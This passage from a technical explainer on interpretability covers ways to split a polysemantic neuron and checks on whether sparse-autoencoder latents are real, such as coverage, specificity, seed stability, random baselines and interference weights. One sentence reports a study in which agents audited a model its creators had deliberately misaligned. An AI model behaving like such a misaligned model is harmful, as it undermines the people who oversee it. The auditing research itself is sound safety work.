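where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can end up at any strength. The loss has three aims: the components should add up to the original weights, the model's output should stay the same under this random weakening, and the total importance should be low.

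*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the stochastic version did not protect against deliberately damaging choices of $r_c$ and had no term that favoured simple components. VPD adds protection against such choices, and it favours simple components through a penalty based on how frequently components matter.

Removing components adversarially is a harder test than weakening them at random. Suppose, hypothetically, that the method labels 100 components unimportant on some input, but 50 of them each raise a logit by 0.1 and the other 50 each lower it by 0.1. At full strength, their effects cancel. Weakening them at random typically changes the logit by about 0.3, which is easy to overlook. An adversary who removes all the components that raise the logit and keeps all those that lower it changes the logit by 5. Components that pass the adversarial test are therefore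 much more likely to be unnecessary on that input.

The earlier work used mainly toy models or parts of larger ones, whereas VPD has decomposed a whole language model with 67 million parameters, including its attention layers, which SAEs and transcoders have had difficulty with. The researchers also traced how components combine to produce the model's predictions on some prompts. In a small exploratory project, fine-tuning only selected components of the same model gave better results when the changes were restricted to one component whose description mentioned only German. This is a hint, from a single case, that at least one component is specific enough to be useful.

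VPD's developers think it is more or less ready for models that people care about, but the 67-million-parameter model they used it on is about half the size of GPT-2 small. For now, VPD is most useful to researchers who want to know how a small model computes something, and it isn't a practical way to explain one neuron in a large model.

### Training a model that mixes less

The remaining option is to change the model's training so that it has fewer mixed neurons to begin with. Softmax linear units, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, make neurons in a layer compete. Each neuron's input $x_i$ becomes

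$$x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

so a strong neuron suppresses weaker ones. If the invented neuron has an input of 2 on a symbol and the only other neuron has an input of 4, their outputs are about 0.24 and 3.5. The weaker mode nearly disappears whenever another neuron responds more strongly.

According to Foote's summary, this moved the mixing into other neurons and a normalisation step instead of eliminating it. Normalisation can enlarge small activations again, so a model can still use information that looks negligible in the neurons. This fits the later finding that even a layer with one active neuron per token has mixed neurons.

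OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, from November 2025, limit the number of connections instead of the number of activations. Training forces most of the weights to be exactly zero, so each neuron has only a few input and output connections. When the researchers removed everything a model didn't need for a particular task, the neurons that remained often corresponded to recognisable concepts, with few connections between them. A neuron like the invented one would need separate connections to detect author names, statistics and formulas, and each neuron has few.

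At a given size, a model with sparser weights is easier to interpret but predicts text less well. Larger models had a better trade-off, but the researchers could not yet keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, which is far too few for most practical uses. Training a new sparse model also does little to explain a mixed neuron in an existing model, although OpenAI had some early results on using sparse models to explain ordinary ones.

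### Describing an activation in words

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method that describes an activation in words, whereas an SAE splits it into features. One language model turns an activation vector from the residual stream into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the vector from that description. Reinforcement learning trains the two together to make the rebuilt vector accurate. The description covers the whole activation on one token, so it might mention a citation, a medical topic and a likely closing bracket. It doesn't identify which neuron or direction carries each of these, or give the analyst separate parts to switch off. For the invented neuron, an analyst could compare descriptions from many firings to find what the contexts share, but would need another method to split them. The descriptions are more useful for auditing a model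 than for separating features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that AI agents with access to them did better than other agents at investigating a model that its creators had deliberately misaligned.

### Choosing a method

To study one neuron in an existing model, an analyst can try both ROTATE and neuron embeddings, since neither takes much compute. ROTATE searches only the weights and neuron embeddings sort real examples, so finding the same modes with both is better evidence than either result alone. If the analyst then needs to control the modes separately, factorising the layer is the next step that takes the least compute. A transcoder is worth the extra compute mainly for tracing circuits.

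| Method | Data needed | Training cost | Unit produced | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation ranges | Text with category labels | None | A range of one neuron's activations | Fails when the modes' ranges overlap |
| Neuron embeddings | A neuron's activating examples | None | Clusters of examples | Gives no part to switch off |
| ROTATE | None to find channels, some text to describe them | Minutes for 100 neurons | Directions within a neuron's weights | Finds only concepts that match vocabulary tokens |
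| Matrix factorisation | A few hundred sentences | Low | Groups of neurons that fire together | Untested beyond 400 features |
| Transcoder | Tens of millions of tokens or more | Similar to an SAE | Latents that imitate an MLP | May reach the output by a different route |
| Parameter decomposition | Text to run the model on | A decomposition of the whole model | Components of the weights | Results so far are for small models |
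| Weight-sparse transformer | A full training corpus | A new model | Neurons with few connections | Less capable than an ordinary model |
| Natural language autoencoder | Residual stream activations | Reinforcement learning on two language models | A written description of one activation | Doesn't separate the parts |

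## Checking that the separated parts are real

Suppose an analyst has split the invented neuron into three latents with the labels "citation years", "statistical symbols" and "subscripts". Sensible labels don't prove that the split is real. The analyst should run four checks, starting with the cheapest:

1. Coverage: the three latents together account for the neuron's firings in every mode, and the model predicts text almost as well from the dictionary's reconstruction as from the real activations.
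2. Specificity: switching off each latent harms predictions in its own mode only.
3. Stability: dictionaries trained from other random starting points contain the same three latents.
4. Baselines: the split does better than one from a dictionary or model that has learned very little.

A split can pass all four and still be less useful than a simpler method.

### Coverage

A dictionary trained on the neuron's own layer also rebuilds the neuron's activation $a$:

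$$a \approx b_n + \sum_i f_i\,d_{i,n}$$

Here $d_{i,n}$ is the entry for this neuron in latent $i$'s direction, and $b_n$ is a constant. If the year latent has an activation of 5 on a citation year and an entry of 0.7, it accounts for $5 \times 0.7 = 3.5$ of the neuron's activation. If the neuron's activation is 4, the remaining 0.5 comes from other latents, the constant or reconstruction error.

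The analyst should do this calculation for each mode separately. Suppose the three latents account for most of the activation on 580 of 600 years, 240 of 250 symbols and 60 of 150 subscripts. They then cover 88% of all firings but only 40% of subscripts. Listing the latents that contribute most on the other 90 subscripts may reveal a fourth part.

The second half of the check is loss recovered, which compares the model's loss with its real activations, with the dictionary's reconstruction of them, and with zeros in their place.

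$$\frac{L_{\text{zeros}}-L_{\text{reconstruction}}}{L_{\text{zeros}}-L_{\text{real}}}$$

If the loss is 5.0 with activations set to zero, 3.1 with the dictionary's reconstruction and 3.0 with the real activations, the dictionary recovers 1.9 / 2.0 = 95% of the loss increase caused by zeroing. Because an average can hide damage to a rare mode, the analyst should also measure the rise in loss within each mode.

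An SAE can explain much of the variance in activations while missing most of the features that produced them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Each SAE had the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features, so recovering them was possible. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK then recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs 7% to 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. An SAE could therefore easily miss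 a rare mode.

### Specificity

To test specificity, the analyst switches off one latent at a time and measures how much next-token loss rises in each mode. The numbers below are invented. The split passes in the first table.

| Latent switched off | After years | After symbols | After subscripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Symbols | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Subscripts | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.21 |

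At least 91% of the damage from each latent falls in its own mode. In the second table, the split fails.

| Latent switched off | After years | After symbols | After subscripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Symbols | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Subscripts | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Here the "years" and "symbols" latents both matter in both modes, so they are still mixed. The "subscripts" latent hardly matters anywhere, even if it fires on every subscript. Either the model doesn't use it or other latents have the same effect.

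Measuring the small entries in the table requires a large sample. If the rise in loss has a standard deviation of 0.5 across examples, 100 examples per mode give a standard error of 0.05, which is too large to distinguish 0.02 from zero. With 2,500 examples, the standard error is 0.01. The analyst should also choose the latents using one set of examples and fill in the table using another, because some latents in a dictionary of 65,000 will fit any small set by chance.

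Three latents with the same output direction, as in the sharding described earlier, could still produce zeros off the diagonal. If the year latent never fires on a symbol, for example, switching it off there can't affect the next token. The analyst can detect this with a swap, replacing the year latent's contribution on citation years with an equally strong contribution in the symbol latent's direction. If the loss stays about 0.5 above normal, the two latents have different effects. If it returns almost to normal, they are interchangeable, and the split has separated the neuron's inputs but not its functions.

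SAEBench has a similar test, targeted probe perturbation, which switches off the latents associated with one class of text and checks whether classifiers for the other classes still work. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs trained on 5 million tokens scored about as well on this test as SAEs trained on 500 million. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary has finished learning its features.

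### Stability across training runs

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the SAEs' random starting weights differed. They then paired the latents one to one to maximise the total cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

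Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoder dictionaries on the same model and data, changing only the random seed, and found that two of them shared only 42% of their latents. For larger dictionaries of 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they compared nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one had no match in the other eight.

Many of the latents without a match in the other run were still interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 on detection. Its assigned partner in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer words.

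Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They argue that researchers should routinely report how consistent their dictionaries are, and that good training choices can make consistency high. Their measure is the average cosine similarity of the paired decoder directions:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big|\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}'_{\pi(i)})\big|$$

where $\mathbf{d}'_{\pi(i)}$ is the partner of latent $i$ in the other run and $m$ is the number of latents. TopK SAEs scored 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma-2-2B, while standard SAEs scored 0.47 and 0.57.

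Paulo and Belrose found the opposite. In their study, standard SAEs were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. The two studies used different models and settings, and Song and colleagues chose the most consistent settings for each design. Their standard SAEs also had many latents that rarely or never fired, which lowers average consistency. Neither ranking seems reliable enough to use for choosing a design.

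An average similarity of 0.8 also doesn't mean that 80% of the latents are shared. In one of Ghosh and colleagues' comparisons, the average was 0.45, but only 2.2% of latents met Paulo and Belrose's standard.

Rare latents are the least consistent across training runs. In Song and colleagues' TopK dictionaries for Pythia-160M, latents that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for those that fired more than 26,700 times. If subscripts are the rarest of the three modes, their latent is the most likely to be missing from another run.

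The matching method has to give every latent a partner, so it pairs the leftover latents with each other. Song and colleagues list two pairs from the lowest of five bands of cosine similarity. In one, a latent for LaTeX and mathematical symbols is paired with a latent that fires at the start of code blocks in Go and Rust. In the other, a latent for citation markers is paired with one that fires on closing brackets at the end of figure captions. GPT-4.1 rated the similarity of these pairs' descriptions 2 and 3 out of 10. The pairs are evidence that these latents have no counterpart in the other run, but they don't show that a latent changed its meaning.

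Training SAEs on more data increases the share of latents that meet Paulo and Belrose's standard. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with versions of the same SAEs trained on 500 million tokens, and the table gives the share for each.

| Training tokens | Standard | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

At 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already very close to that of the 500-million-token versions, so loss recovered is a poor guide to when the latents have settled.

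These percentages may be higher than independent runs would produce. In two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues display, the latent has the same index number in both dictionaries, even though each dictionary has thousands of latents. This suggests that the runs began from the same random weights. Google DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, so agreement between two Gemma Scope dictionaries is weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones.

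When a latent from one run is missing in another, the information it carries may still be there. One run might have latents along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another along (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). No latent in one run closely matches a latent in the other, but both pairs span the same plane. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that this is common. Unstable latents tended to lie in small subspaces that reappeared in other runs. Individually, these latents contributed little to reconstruction or prediction, and they mostly responded to rare surface forms of text.

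To check the invented split, the analyst could train two more dictionaries with new seeds and look for latents that have similar directions and fire on the same examples. If the year latent appears in all three dictionaries, it is unlikely to be an accident of one run. If no single latent matches, the analyst can test whether two or three latents together separate years from the other modes. If they do, the distinction is stable across runs even though the particular latent is not.

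### Comparing with networks that have learned nothing

A good score is more convincing if an untrained network can't get it too. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the normal models with several others:

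- copies with random weights of the same overall size as the trained ones
- copies with random weights everywhere except in the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output
- the models as they were before training began
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token, so that even the same word never looked the same twice

They scored descriptions of 100 latents from each SAE with fuzzing, the test that uses marked tokens. The score was the probability of ranking a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing would score 0.5. The control scored close to 0.5. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped across layers, but the gap between them was wider in the smallest model.

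Latents from a randomised model can be easy to describe because text has structure before any model processes it. Most words are rare, and a random network still gives the same word similar activations each time it appears. One latent from a randomised model fired on the "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Like the single-token latents from Bricken and colleagues' shuffled model, it is easy to describe but doesn't depend on anything the model learned.

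Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activation is spread over different tokens, using the entropy

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $t$. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four has an entropy of 2. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In random ones it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

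That result counts against the strongest reading of the study, that SAEs find nothing a model has learned. Heap and colleagues don't make that claim, and they mention earlier work on chess in which SAEs found much more structure in trained models than in random ones. Their study does show that an average interpretability score can't establish that latents reflect learning. For the invented split, a latent that fires on every `p` would prove little, but one that fires on `p` only in reported statistics is better evidence, because the model has to use the context.

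Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE and kept the trained language model. They froze the decoder directions at random values in one version and the encoder directions in another. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

The soft-frozen version almost matched ordinary SAEs. With BatchTopK, its automated interpretability score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for full training. With JumpReLU, it explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for full training. It also did at least as well on RAVEL, which tests whether an edit can change one fact in a model's output, such as the country Paris is in, without changing another, such as the language spoken there.

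However, a soft-frozen direction is far from random. It must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which lets it turn by up to 37 degrees. A latent that starts at right angles to the citation-year direction can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, whereas a random direction in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The strictly frozen versions did clearly worse on some tests: the frozen decoder explained 58% of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on RAVEL, compared with about 0.73 for full training.

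Sparse probing, which tests how well a single latent can identify a concept such as a text's language or sentiment, gave more worrying results. At one sparsity level, the frozen decoder and the ordinary SAE both scored 0.70, and even the frozen encoder scored 0.65. Each dictionary had 73,728 latents, so almost any concept was bound to correlate with some of them. An analyst who has found a good "citation years" latent can run the same search in a frozen dictionary. If the best latent there does equally well, the original finding is not evidence that the SAE learned a citation feature.

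### Whether the parts are useful

SAEBench scores dictionaries on eight kinds of test. Six are loss recovered, automated interpretability, absorption, sparse probing, targeted probe perturbation and RAVEL. The other two measure whether switching off latents can remove a misleading correlation from a classifier, and whether it can remove knowledge of one subject without harming knowledge of others. Ghosh and colleagues found that the effect of training data varies by test, and that on several tests, SAEs trained on less data sometimes beat the versions trained on 500 million tokens. The test closest to the intended use is therefore a better guide than an average of all eight.

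SAEBench mostly compares one SAE with another. In 2025, several teams compared SAEs with simpler methods, with discouraging results. Kantamneni and colleagues, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that classifiers built on SAE latents had no consistent advantage over ordinary classifiers built on the model's activations, even in difficult conditions such as scarce or mislabelled data. In AxBench, a benchmark for steering and concept detection, prompting was the best steering method, and simple baselines beat SAEs at both tasks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SAE-based classifiers were worse than ordinary linear ones at recognising unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests, and it lowered the priority of its SAE research.

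These results concern concepts the researchers had already chosen. Someone who can label a few hundred citations can train a classifier to find more, and has little reason to expect a latent to do better. A dictionary is more valuable when nobody knows which modes to look for. Peng and colleagues cite a 2025 paper titled *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*. For the invented neuron, the analyst might use an SAE to discover the subscripts, then train a classifier to detect them.

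Work from 2026 has changed what counts as a fair comparison, though it hasn't reversed the negative results. Korznikov and colleagues showed that a partly random dictionary can score about as well as a fully trained one, so a new design should beat both that baseline and older SAEs. Ghosh and colleagues showed that an analyst who needs only good reconstruction can train on far less data. Given Shone and Dunlap's steering results, a dictionary should also beat a single-neuron baseline.

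### Connections that do nothing useful

Even if the three latents pass every check, the connections between them and the rest of the model can be misleading. Directions in the residual stream overlap, so the year latent's output may feed into a later latent for Korean text even though the connection serves no purpose in the model. Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. An earlier note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, suggested that whether a global analysis of a model is possible may depend on whether these weights can be ignored.

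Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 latents. They calculated every direct connection between tokens, positions, latents and output logits, including those through attention. This gave 331 million "virtual weights", about 100 times the number of parameters in the original model.

In one example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN" in the word ACETYLCHOLINE. The largest direct connection from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Someone reading the largest weights would mistake this connection for something the model had learned, but it can only make predictions worse.

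Turner and colleagues score connections in two ways. Effectiveness is how much a connection changes the model's output probabilities. For a connection that adds $a$ to one token's logit, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[a^2\,p(1-p)\big]$$

where $p$ is the token's probability and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over text. If $a$ is 2 and $p$ is 0.5, the contribution to this average is 0.5. If $p$ is 0.0001, it is about 0.0002, some 2,500 times smaller. A large connection to an implausible token therefore has little effect.

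Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the connection is removed. In the example with $a$ = 2 and $p$ = 0.5, removing the connection raises the loss by 1.43 if the token is the correct one and lowers it by 0.57 if it isn't. If all cases were like this, the connection would be helpful overall if the token were correct in more than about 28% of them.

The most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful. The moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful, so filtering by effectiveness can't remove all the interference. Effectiveness is still a much better guide than size to which connections are helpful. Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07.

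What remained was still complex. In a random sample, 47.6% of connections had a positive average helpfulness. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the connections provide 90% of the total benefit, but that is still about 8 million, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. They suspect that a better set of components would need fewer connections, and acknowledge that some of their transcoder's latents were polysemantic.

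Measuring helpfulness for every connection took too much computation even in this tiny model. An analyst with three separated latents can instead test only the strongest connections from each, removing them one at a time on text from that latent's mode. If removing the year latent's connection to the Korean latent changes nothing, the connection doesn't belong in an explanation of how the model handles citations.
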